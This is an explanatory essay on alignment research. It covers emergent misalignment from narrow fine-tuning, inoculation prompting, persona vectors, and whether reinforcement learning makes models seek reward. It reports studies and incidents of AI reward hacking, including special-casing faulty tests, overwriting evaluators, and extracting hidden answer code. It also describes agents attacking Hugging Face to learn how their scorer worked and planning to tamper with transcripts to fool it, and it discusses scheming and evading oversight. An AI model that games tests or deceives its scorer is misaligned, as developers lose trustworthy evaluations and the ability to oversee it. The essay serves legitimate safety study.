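Surprisingly, being harmful on every topic helps a model imitate bad medical advice. One explanation from the researchers is that a model that is harmful only on medical questions has to detect which questions are medical, and sometimes fails. When it fails on a training example, it answers like the original model, which gives harmful answers very little probability, so the cross-entropy loss on that example is high.

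Suppose the broad model always gives the next token of the bad advice a probability of 0.6, for a loss of 0.51. The narrow model gives it 0.7 when the condition works and 0.0001 when it fails. If the condition fails 5% of the time, the narrow model's average probability is higher, at 0.665, but so is its average loss, at 0.80. The narrow model has the higher loss whenever the condition fails more than about 1.7% of the time.

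A good objection to this explanation is that language models can easily tell whether a question is medical, and an unsure model could treat the question as medical. That would avoid the high-loss failures without making the model praise dictators. If the model almost never misjudges whether a question is medical, the explanation doesn't work. The researchers had not measured how the loss varied from token to token, and they offered the explanation only as a possibility.

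Another suggestion is that models learn simple rules well sooner. A model that has to learn a condition as well as a behaviour takes longer to learn the condition well, so its loss is higher after the same amount of training. This fits the experience of one commenter, who found it much easier to change a model's general manner than to teach it an arbitrary condition, such as answering well only after a password.

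Neither explanation can apply to every possible network. A model that copied the broad model on medical questions and the original model on all others would have the same training loss as the broad model. The broad solution's advantage therefore depends on what training could reach by making these small changes to this starting point.

With that restriction, the loss favoured the outcome that occurred, and people had misjudged which solution had the lower loss. This supports loss arguments as explanations but is less encouraging for prediction, because the researchers found out which solution had the lower loss by training both and measuring them, after they already knew how the ordinary model behaved.

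### Training loss and the amount of misalignment

If lower loss favours broad misalignment, models that fit the narrow data better should be more misaligned. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, fine-tuned two models with 32 billion weights each, and Phi-4, on several narrow datasets. In most cases, answers to unrelated questions became more harmful as the training loss fell, roughly in line with the drop in its logarithm.

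Two of the datasets contained answers that people had written to chemistry questions on a public website. Researchers usually get bad advice by instructing another language model to write it, so the fine-tuned model might be learning to follow the same hidden instruction. Human-written answers are a useful check on this possibility. Fine-tuning on the most downvoted answers also caused broad misalignment. Fine-tuning on the most upvoted ones did too, to a lesser degree, which suggests that part of the effect comes from fine-tuning weakening earlier safety training.

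Zhang and colleagues then looked for solutions that fit the narrow data equally well but were less misaligned. They fine-tuned one model on risky financial advice and varied how the step size changed during training. Some schedules repeatedly raised the step size, which could in principle move the weights from one low-loss region to another. They looked for pairs of runs in which the one with lower loss was also better aligned.

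On 24 test questions, the largest gap in such a pair was about 17 points out of 100. On 320 questions designed to provoke harmful answers, it was about 2 points, so most of the larger gap was probably noise. Across runs, loss accounted for up to 71% of the variation in alignment on the 320 questions (a correlation of up to 0.84) and about a quarter on 200 ordinary questions (a correlation of about 0.5).

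This search was fairly weak, because none of the schedules favours a narrow solution over a broad one. Soligo, Turner and others had already found a narrow solution with their penalty. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) found in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* that the choice of layers to train also makes a difference.

They fine-tuned five models on answers that were either unsafe or sycophantic (excessively flattering or agreeable). They varied the step size, weight decay, amount of data and other settings, and measured how often each model showed the behaviour inside and outside the training subject. The two rates approximately followed

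Φ⁻¹(rate outside) = α + β × Φ⁻¹(rate inside),

where Φ is the same normal distribution function as in the sine-wave example. If α were −0.5 and β were 0.6, a model that gave unsafe answers to 50% of medical questions would do so on 31% of questions about home repairs. At 84% on medical questions, it would reach 54% on home repairs.

Most settings moved a model along this line without changing the line itself. Stronger weight decay, for example, made the unsafe behaviour spread less mainly because the model learned less of it. Training only the last three layers changed the line, however. For medical advice and home repairs, the slope β was 0.37 with the last three layers and 0.63 with the first three, and training the last three gave the lower slope for all ten pairs of subjects.

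Mukherjee and colleagues found that when a model learned to give unsafe advice well, training only its late layers made this behaviour spread less to other subjects, even without a training penalty on those subjects. Sycophancy spread almost completely whichever layers they trained. They don't know why depth matters for unsafe advice. They note that a steering vector elicits the most unsafe answers when added in the middle layers, so where a model represents the behaviour most strongly doesn't explain the pattern.

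### Response length and different kinds of misalignment

Cross-entropy covers every token of an answer, so a model can lower it by matching the length and style of the examples as well as their advice. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) encountered this in *An Emergent Mirage* when they fine-tuned a 14-billion-weight model on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. The first stage caused broad misalignment, as expected. Training on 40 safe examples then seemed to remove it, and the second round of risky advice didn't bring it back.

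However, the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When their lengths were similar, the second round of training on risky advice could misalign the model again, so the lasting cure was largely an effect of response length.

Rao and colleagues also looked for the sudden rotation in the adapter's weights that earlier work had linked to the start of misalignment. They found such rotations, but not at consistent times. They conclude that emergent misalignment is more brittle than earlier papers suggest. However, they did reproduce the misalignment, and their results are stronger evidence about the cure than about the misalignment itself. The results also come from one model and mainly one dataset.

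Measurement is a problem in its own right. Many studies report a single misalignment rate, often from the same eight questions. Domingues and colleagues built a benchmark called EMERGE that measures eight behaviours separately, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy, with 3,202 test items. It leaves out items from the subject of the fine-tuning data. For a behaviour that a model shows at a rate r before fine-tuning and r′ afterwards, the score is

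(r′ − r)/(1 − r),

the share of the remaining room for harm that fine-tuning used up. A rise from 60% to 80% scores 0.5, as does a rise from zero to 50%.

Eight models were fine-tuned on 13 datasets with the same procedure, and their average scores differed widely. Ministral-3-14B had the highest score, 0.565, but it also lost nearly seven percentage points on tests of ability, so some of its bad answers may reflect lost competence. Llama-3.3-70B scored 0.306, Gemma-4-31B 0.079 and Qwen3.8-27B 0.001. The scores had no clear relationship with model size.

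Fine-tuning had converged for Qwen3.8-27B, yet its overall rate of misaligned answers rose only from 13.5% to 13.7%. This result counts against any simple rule that fitting harmful data makes a model broadly harmful. Domingues and colleagues suggest that the model's unusual architecture may be responsible, because their adapters changed the attention weights in only 16 of its 64 layers. They trained each combination of model and dataset only once, so they can't tell how much of the variation comes from the random seed.

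The single rate reflected the overall amount of change fairly well, but often not which behaviours had changed. When two fine-tuned models had identical rates on the eight usual questions, their largest difference on any one behaviour was typically 0.28, compared with 0.07 from measurement noise. Averaged over the eight models, fine-tuning on insecure code produced a rate of zero on the usual questions but raised discrimination by 0.18. So the original result with GPT-4o doesn't hold for every model, and a prediction that a model "will become misaligned" leaves out which behaviours will change.

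### The same answers under a different instruction

Tan and colleagues found an easy way to change how a model generalises while keeping every answer in the training data the same. In their simplest experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths questions whose answers were always in Spanish and in capital letters. The model learned to use Spanish and capitals in ordinary conversation too. They then repeated the training with the sentence "You always speak in Spanish." in front of each example. When that sentence was left out at test time, the new model replied in English, but still often in capitals.

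Inoculation prompting adds an instruction asking for a habit to the training examples that show it, so that the model shows the habit less when the instruction is later absent. It also works when two habits never occur together. A model trained on an equal mixture of Spanish and French answers later replied in Spanish about 60% of the time and in French about 40%. When only the Spanish examples came with an instruction to reply in Spanish, the trained model reliably replied in French.

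The same method reduces emergent misalignment. Adding the sentence "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples greatly reduced the broad misalignment that models learned from insecure code, from examples of cheating on tasks, and even from a harmless dataset in which the assistant expresses strange tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. The models still learned the narrow behaviour.

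The content of the instruction matters. With insecure code, an instruction that described the flawed code worked, but a very similar one with no mention of the flaws didn't.

Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the unwanted behaviour less surprising, so training has less to change. For a token with probability p, the slope of the loss, −log p, with respect to the token's score is p − 1. If the model gives a Spanish word a probability of 0.001 without the instruction, the slope is −0.999. If the instruction raises the probability to 0.95, the slope is −0.05, so the initial push towards Spanish is about 20 times weaker.

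Every training example includes the instruction to speak Spanish, so the data fit both "always speak Spanish" and "speak Spanish when told to". The model apparently learns something closer to the conditional rule. Training on bad medical advice instead taught it the unconditional rule, to give bad advice in general, so a general bias against conditional rules can't explain both results. A better explanation is that the original model already follows instructions, so it needs almost no change to learn the conditional rule for Spanish. It has no existing habit of giving bad advice only about medicine.

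An experiment with invented associations tested this more directly. The researchers first taught a smaller model that an assistant called Bob speaks Spanish and one called Alice writes in capitals. Then they trained it on Spanish answers in capitals with either "You are Bob" or "You are Alice" in front. "You are Bob" suppressed Spanish about as well as the plain instruction did. "You are Alice" had a much weaker effect on capitals, and the researchers don't know why. This is decent evidence that what a model has already learned affects how it generalises, though only one of the two associations worked as well as hoped.

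Inoculation doesn't remove the behaviour completely, since other prompts can still bring it out. Models inoculated on insecure code showed broad misalignment when a prompt merely described how the model writes code. According to Domingues and colleagues, Dubiński and others found in 2026 that some remedies produce models that pass standard tests but misbehave when the context resembles their training. Tan and colleagues also tested only fine-tuning on fixed answers, not reinforcement learning.

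### Weird generalisation

Narrow data can have broad effects that have little to do with harm. Betley and others gave the name *weird generalisation* to a wider family of such results. In one, they trained a model to give bird names from the 19th century, and it then behaved as though it came from the 19th century in general, as *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes.

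We can understand this result by imagining that fine-tuning works like guessing who wrote the examples. Suppose that in the pretraining text, 19th-century writers who use such names are 100 times as common as modern writers who use them only for birds. Both kinds of writer would give the same answers about birds, so by Bayes' rule the odds in favour of a 19th-century writer stay at 100 to 1 however many bird names we add.

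This is an analogy, and it is easier to apply once the result is known. For insecure code, it could have supported a prediction of either carelessness or malice. Most people who write insecure code are careless rather than malicious, which suggests that the model should become a careless programmer. But someone who gives a user unsafe code without a warning may well be malicious. Insecure code written as an educational example doesn't imply this. To make a firm prediction, we would need to know which kinds of writer the model associates with the data, and how strongly.

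### Forecasts from the model's activations

Researchers can measure some of these associations before fine-tuning. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes directions in a model's activations that correspond to character traits, such as sycophancy. To find such a direction, one can subtract the average activations on answers without the trait from those on answers with it. One can then compare how far the training answers and the model's own answers to the same questions lie along that direction. If the training answers lie much further along it, we would expect fine-tuning to strengthen the trait.

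A summary of *Persona vectors* on the forum LessWrong says that this difference "does a good job" of predicting which datasets would cause which traits. It can also pick out individual training examples likely to cause them. The method needs no fine-tuning run, but someone has to choose the traits in advance, so it could easily miss a change nobody thought to look for.

*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that persona vectors form early in pretraining, and that vectors from early versions of a model still steer the finished chat model. This is a reason to expect them to be useful, since fine-tuning can then strengthen or weaken a trait the model already represents, which is probably easier than building a new one.

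Zhang and colleagues tried to predict which individual questions would get harmful answers after fine-tuning. They recorded the model's activations on each question before fine-tuning, measured their squared size along 150 random directions, and fitted a linear formula to the alignment scores after fine-tuning. On questions not used to fit it, the formula explained between 20% and 50% of the variation in scores, whether the activations came from the chat model or its pretrained version. Fitting the formula requires scores from a model that has already been fine-tuned, so the method can predict which other questions will get harmful answers but can't be used to decide whether the fine-tuning is safe to start.

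In one study, the more similar a question's activations were to those of the training questions before fine-tuning, the more similarly fine-tuning shifted them. In a middle layer, the earlier similarity explained about 84% of the variation in how closely the shifts matched, compared with 3% for random directions. In the final layer it explained only 26%. These figures concern changes in activations, which needn't correspond to harmful answers.

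The line that Mukherjee and colleagues found gives more accurate forecasts, but using it requires more information. They fitted it to four of their models and used it to predict how often the fifth would show the behaviour outside the training subject. The predictions explained a median of 67% of the variation for unsafe answers and 94% for sycophancy. To make such a prediction, a developer must first fine-tune the new model and measure its behaviour on the training subject. The line must also hold for that model, and one model in the study had a slope of 0.16 for one pair of subjects, while the others ranged from 0.39 to 0.66.

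*Alignment Forecasting* (2026) sets the harder task of predicting the outcome before anyone fine-tunes the model. Its benchmark covers 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of failure. For a given model, dataset and kind of failure, a forecaster estimates the probability that fine-tuning will significantly increase the failure. The paper's forecaster does well above chance without running the model, and its forecasts can help developers choose training data. Beating chance is a modest standard, however, and the paper describes the field as at an early stage.

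## Whether training for reward produces models that seek reward

Fine-tuning on fixed answers trains a model to imitate them. Reinforcement learning instead scores the model's own actions, and many people infer from this that the model will come to care about the score. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Reinforcement learning favours whatever behaviour scores well.
2. A model that aims at the score scores best, because it also collects the points that developers award by mistake.
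3. So training produces a model that aims at the score.

Suppose a coding agent gets a reward for passing a set of tests, and one of the tests expects a wrong answer. A model that only tries to write correct code fails that test, but a model that aims for a high score adds a special case that returns the wrong answer.

Evidence for this argument often doesn't distinguish reward hacking, which is a behaviour, from reward-seeking, which is a motive. A model hacks its reward when it scores well by exploiting a fault in the score, and it seeks reward when it chooses actions because it expects them to score well. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards, where the grader is whatever process scores its outputs. A model can hack without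 seeking reward if it has merely picked up the habit of making failing tests pass.

### What the update strengthens

Policy-gradient methods, a common form of reinforcement learning, change the weights after an action by

w ← w + η × Gₜ × ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ).

Here sₜ is the situation at step t, aₜ is the action the model took, and π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability it gave that action. The gradient ∇ log π is the direction that makes the action more probable, and η is the step size. The return Gₜ adds up the rewards from that step onwards:

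Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …,

where γ is a number up to 1 that gives later rewards less weight. Developers usually subtract an average return from Gₜ, so that actions with below-average results become less likely.

The reward enters this formula only as a multiplier. It determines how much the weights change and whether the change makes the action more or less likely. How that change is distributed across the weights depends on how the network produced the action.

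Suppose the coding agent has two possible motives for adding the special case. Let its score for doing so be u·h + v·g, where h is the strength of a habit of making failing tests pass, g is the strength of a thought about the grader, and u and v are weights. If p is the probability of adding the special case, the slope of log p is (1 − p)h with respect to u and (1 − p)g with respect to v. If the agent acted purely from habit, with h = 1 and g = 0, a reward increases u and leaves v unchanged. If the habit and the thought were equally active, a reward increases both weights equally. So the update strengthens whatever contributed to the rewarded action, much as each weight in the corridor grew in proportion to its input.

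However, some motives lead to higher rewards than others, and the formula favours these over many episodes. A reasoning model chooses its written thoughts token by token, so they count as actions too. Suppose it starts an episode by thinking about the grader with probability q, and that this leads to an average reward R₁, compared with R₂ when it goes straight to the task. The average push on the log-odds of thinking about the grader is then

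q × (1 − q) × R₁ − (1 − q) × q × R₂ = q(1 − q)(R₁ − R₂).

The push is zero if both ways of starting earn the same reward, or if the model never thinks about the grader, however much reward it would gain by doing so. With an advantage of 0.1, the push is about 0.001 when q is 1% and 0.025 when q is 50%. With very small steps, a model that starts with q at 0.01% takes about 93 times as long to reach 50% as one that starts at 1%. So the argument from reward holds only if the model thinks about its grader often enough at the start and earns more when it does.

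### Turner's objection

Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that reward shapes an agent's habits and need not become its goal. He calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting the reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting the reward. For example, a reward-optimising robot trained to put rubbish in a bin would press its trainer's reward button and leave the rubbish on the floor.

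While the robot learns, its actions come from computations such as "if there is rubbish ahead, pick it up", so reward strengthens those computations. If the robot later finds out what the button does, it has no obvious reason to press it, because thoughts about the button have never led to a rewarded action. Turner compares this to training the robot in a blue room, where nobody would expect it to start putting rubbish away for the sake of the blue walls.

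He has two replies to the claim that training selects for agents with high reward. The first is that evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing animals whose main goal is to spread their genes, so selecting for something doesn't guarantee an agent that aims at it. The second is that selecting for reward also selects, equally strongly, for anything that always comes with it. If the agent gets a reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training selects for reaching the goal and for reaching red objects as strongly as it selects for reward.

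The first reply shows that the inference is invalid, though its conclusion could still be true. The second holds only while reward always matches success at the task. Suppose 5% of a coding agent's tasks have a faulty test. An agent that aims at correct code then loses reward on those tasks, so training discourages that aim. But an agent that aims at passing tests loses nothing, so it does as well as one that aims at reward. Faulty scores therefore favour hacking, but do not necessarily favour seeking reward over seeking to pass tests.

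Textbooks contain proofs that certain algorithms converge on the policy with the highest reward. Turner points out that these proofs assume far more exploration than any real agent can survive. If the proofs applied to people, everyone would travel to the other side of the world for a sufficiently rewarding drug. He adds that an intelligent robot that cares about putting rubbish away would avoid pressing a button that gives it reward, since pressing it would train the robot to care about something else. This argument works only if the robot forms its values before it learns about reward.

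Language models learn about reward and graders first, during pretraining, so q in the example above may be well above zero before reinforcement learning starts. Turner said in his essay that he hadn't yet analysed pretrained models, and he has since given up the claim that thoughts about reward would come too late for training to strengthen them. He still maintains that exploiting a bad test is different from wanting the reward signal itself. The learning rule also doesn't limit what the network learns to compute, so policy gradients could in principle train a network to plan its actions to get reward.

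### Several motives behind one coding episode

In December 2025, Mallen and Shlegeris published the behavioural selection model, a framework for comparing these possibilities. They use a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows lead from actions to their consequences, to work out which "cognitive patterns" act during training in ways that cause training to keep them. Cognitive patterns are the parts of a network's processing that drive its choices.

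In the coding episode, the chain starts when the agent adds the special case. This makes the faulty test pass, so the grader gives a reward. The reward strengthens the pattern that chose the special case, which gives it more influence on how the finished model behaves in use. That influence could in turn give it power in the long run. A pattern can aim at any link in this chain and still add the special case:

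| What the pattern aims at | Why it adds the special case | What it might do after training |
|---|---|---|
| Passing tests | The test passes | Game tests where there are any, and otherwise follow other habits |
| Reward in this episode | Passing brings a reward | Overwrite its own reward if it finds a way |
| Influence on the finished model | Reward strengthens the pattern | Give up reward when that helps it stay in use |
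| Long-term power | Influence may lead to power | Disable oversight when it expects to succeed |

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* groups the second and third rows together as fitness-seekers, which want to do well in the selection process for its own sake. The first row describes one part of a "kludge", a collection of narrow drives that together score well across the training tasks, and the last row describes a schemer. All three kinds can behave in approximately the fittest way, so we can't predict from selection alone which one training will produce.

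The choice then depends on inductive biases, which Redwood Research calls implicit priors. It suggests that a single goal that applies everywhere might have an advantage over a kludge, since training can strengthen that goal on every task. A schemer also has such a goal, but if its extra reasoning never changes what it does in training, it may lose that reasoning and become a fitness-seeker. These are versions of the simplicity and speed arguments about scheming, and nobody has measured either effect in a large model.

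Even fitness-seekers can aim at different quantities. The formula strengthens an action according to its return, so a pattern could aim at the return on its current action rather than the total reward for the episode. If the only reward comes at the end, as is standard for language models, both aims lead to the same choices. But suppose an agent can take a reward of 1 now or 1.05 ten steps later, and the discount factor γ is 0.99. An agent that aims at the undiscounted total waits for the 1.05. An agent that aims at return takes the 1, because it values the later reward at only 1.05 × 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.95.

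In later clarifications, Mallen stressed that people often observe reward hacking without asking which of these motives caused it. He also accepted the criticism that the model leaves out reflection, in which an AI system thinks about its own aims and changes them, and said that reflection might be the main cause of AI motives. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes one way reflection could change an AI's motives. An AI that has learned to seek reward may find that doing so makes little sense once training is over. Thinking about what to do instead could lead it to a more ambitious goal, which it might pass on to other copies of itself through shared notes. In that case, we couldn't predict the AI's later motives from selection during training, even if we knew all the inductive biases.

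### Cheating in a capability test

There is now plenty of evidence for the behaviour. METR (2026), an organisation that tests what AI models can do, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks in June 2026. It detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR defined cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy that the task ruled out. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

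The model cheated so often that METR considers none of its estimates of the model's time horizon robust. The time horizon is the length of task, measured in working time for a skilled person, at which the model succeeds on 50% of attempts. Counting the cheating attempts as failures gave about 11 hours, with a 95% interval from 5 to 40 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours.

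This cheating is roughly the behaviour that the argument from reward predicts, and people made that prediction before these models existed. It is much weaker evidence that the models seek reward, because a habit of getting tests to pass by any available means would produce the same cheating. METR also notes that the wording of the instructions can affect the rate of cheating. Its researchers saw the model reason about the evaluation environment, but they were mainly measuring the model's abilities and didn't try to find out why it cheated.

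### The same hacks under different instructions

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and others at Anthropic studied models that learned to hack during the kind of training the company uses for its products. According to Højmark and colleagues' summary of this and related work, training on overt hacking made models behave worse on prompts unlike the training tasks. Inoculation prompting, which here means changing the instructions to allow the hacks, partly prevented this. This is evidence against the view that only the score matters, since on that view two models that learned the same hacks for the same rewards should turn out alike.

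*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports a similar experiment. Models became clearly more misaligned around the time they started to hack, while models that never learned to hack did not. When the training instructions presented hacking as acceptable, the models that hacked were about as well aligned as those that never hacked.

The argument from reward didn't predict that models would generalise differently when their instructions permitted hacking, since hacking was rewarded either way. The policy-gradient formula helps explain the difference, because the instructions are part of the situation sₜ. A model that hacks with permission can learn to do what its instructions allow, while one that hacks without permission may learn to ignore what its developers want. But the formula alone doesn't imply that models will generalise in this way.

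*Shallow Beliefs* also tested whether the same protection was possible without changing the instructions. In this test, a model was trained on invented documents from which it could learn that reward hacking is compatible with being well aligned. The model then expressed this belief when asked directly, in debates, and under prompts designed to talk it out of the belief. It also described its own hacks more favourably. Yet the training on documents did not protect against the broader misalignment. So training can change what a model says about its hacks without changing how it generalises from them.

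### More hacking without any rewarded hacks

In *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels*, Azarbal and colleagues (2025) went further and removed all hacks from the training data. They gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems, each with one incorrect test. They told it to pass the tests even if this needed a special case, and warned that it wouldn't get a reward otherwise. The model hacked 28% of the time. The researchers sampled ten answers per problem, selected ones without hacks, and removed any hacks that remained.

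They then fine-tuned the model on these honest answers, but without the instructions that had encouraged hacking. The model hacked significantly more on new problems from the same source than it had before fine-tuning. When they kept the instructions in the training examples, it hacked less than it had before fine-tuning. Training on honest answers without the instructions produced nearly as much hacking as ordinary training on hacks alone.

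The honest answers included the model's written reasoning, which often focused on the tests. The model mentioned the tests in half of the samples, said it intended to pass them in 32%, and noticed that one was wrong in 20%. In one sample, it considered working around the incorrect expected results, then decided to write the correct logic first. The fine-tuned model apparently learned to think about the tests more than to resist them.

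The argument from reward gives no reason to expect this increase in hacking, since no training example showed a successful hack. The result also fits poorly with the plain loss argument. A model with the lowest possible loss on these examples would never hack, because none of the examples do. Fine-tuning didn't reach that loss, and it changed the model's reasoning in a way that made hacking more likely. However, the filter removed any problem where all ten answers were hacks, so the training problems were probably less likely to elicit hacks than the test problems.

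Models sometimes pick up hidden traits from the outputs of a model with the same starting weights, so the researchers also trained other OpenAI models on the same answers. In every case, leaving out the original instructions led to more hacking than keeping them. They tested only this coding task and a multiple-choice version of it, and used fine-tuning rather than full reinforcement learning. They think this effect almost certainly doesn't explain why leading models hack today.

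Turner, who suggested the project, counts the result as a success for his view that reward strengthens the computations behind an action, though he admits his prediction was not precise. Other researchers replied that many people would have given the right answer a reasonable probability if they had seen the set-up in advance. One of them thought Turner's view deserved credit mainly for suggesting an interesting experiment, which seems fair.

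*Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* (2026) generates answers under instructions that discourage misbehaviour, then trains the model as though the instructions had allowed misbehaviour. This prevented models from learning to write special cases for incorrect tests, overwrite the functions that evaluate their code, and flatter users. The faulty training signal stayed the same, so it doesn't by itself determine whether a model learns to exploit it.

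### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Testing the motive directly requires changing what a model thinks will score well while keeping the task the same. Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, did this by training two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. In the other, these preferences are swapped. They used documents because a capable model might recognise a statement in the prompt as a test.

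They then gave both copies a coding task that the model could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. They used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved early and late in a long run of reinforcement learning, without any safety training. These are the rates at which the models broke the promise:

| Version of o3 | Grader said to reward finishing | Grader said to reward honesty | Difference |
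|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The large difference late in the run is the best evidence so far that reinforcement learning can produce reward-seeking. A model with only a fixed habit of finishing tasks should break the promise about equally often in both cases. The early version shows that the documents alone don't have such a large effect.

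The same pattern appeared in questions of coding style, such as whether to use double quotes. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the models increasingly followed the grader's preference over that of users or developers as training went on. When the documents described a disagreement that didn't involve the grader, the models' preferences changed comparatively little. The average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 percentage points for the open model gpt-oss-120b and 86 points for a version that had learned to hack.

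These results support the argument from reward much better than the cheating rates do, but they have limits. The trend over the o3 run was stronger in some evaluations than in others. Even in the early version, both sets of documents lowered the rate of broken promises, perhaps because they made honesty more prominent. Højmark and colleagues also treat reward-seeking as varying with context. A model may think about graders in coding tasks that resemble its training but try to please the user in ordinary conversation.

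They expect reward-seeking to grow with more reinforcement learning, because tracking the grader's preferences works in many environments. They also doubt that more varied training data would remove it. In CoinRun, moving the coin in some levels made a policy of moving right score badly, so training could correct that policy. A competent reward-seeker adapts to whatever the new examples reward, so adding examples may never give it a lower score than a model with the intended goal.

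### Motives in the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during an evaluation of their hacking skills. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), two from METR and one from Redwood Research, examined the agents' reasoning in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve in the permitted way. They had already found another way to produce the correct answers, but believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained by cheating. According to the investigators, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answer keys. When the agents wrote about tampering with their transcripts, they always aimed to fool the scorer, never human readers.

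When having the right answer wasn't enough to get credit, the agents pursued the credit. This fits reward-seeking well, and a simple habit of finding correct answers doesn't explain it. Some of their other behaviour fits less well. Agents volunteered for experiments that could make them fail their own tasks but would give the other agents information about the scorer. Redwood Research expects a pure reward-seeker to report another copy's misbehaviour if that raises its own reward, so such an agent shouldn't sacrifice its chance of success to help the group.

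There are several possible explanations. Some of the volunteers had little to lose, because they believed the scorer would reject them anyway. OpenAI had also trained the agents to work together in some situations, and they often expressed a general wish to help their "peers". A mixture of drives, including one to score well and one to cooperate, seems to fit the incident better than any single goal. The investigators did not examine how training had produced the behaviour. They also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, and worried that its summaries might be too charitable to the agents.

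### Experiments that would separate the motives

Højmark and colleagues' method can distinguish reward-seeking from fixed habits, but it can't distinguish a model that wants reward for its own sake from a schemer that wants it as a means to something else. The same approach might do so if the documents changed what the model believes reward leads to. For example, the model could come to believe that its developers will delete it after the current task however well it scores. A model that values reward in itself would still have a reason to exploit the grader, but a schemer that scored well only to keep its influence would not, unless it cared about what later models did.

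Developers could check whether a model seeks reward with what Redwood Research calls an honest test. They offer the model full control over its own weights and training in an isolated environment, and truthfully explain the situation. A model that cares only about reward in the current episode should set its reward to the maximum, even if this means the developers won't release it. A schemer, a model that wants influence, and a model with the goals its developers intended should all decline, so declining wouldn't show that the model is safe.

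Both tests depend on what the model believes. In an honest test, a reward-seeker may suspect that the developers will interrupt it and train it to behave differently. Højmark and colleagues found models that treated a conflict between the grader and the users as a test. In one case, a model sided with the users because it thought the graders would reward this. A reward-seeker then gives the same answer as a well-intentioned model, and only its reasoning distinguishes the two.

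A model trained against a test it failed may learn either to seek reward less or to disbelieve the next honest test. A drop in ordinary cheating is ambiguous in the same way. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, since this suggested that OpenAI would also notice more serious problems. If future models misbehaved much less, METR could become more concerned, because those models might have learned to avoid detection.
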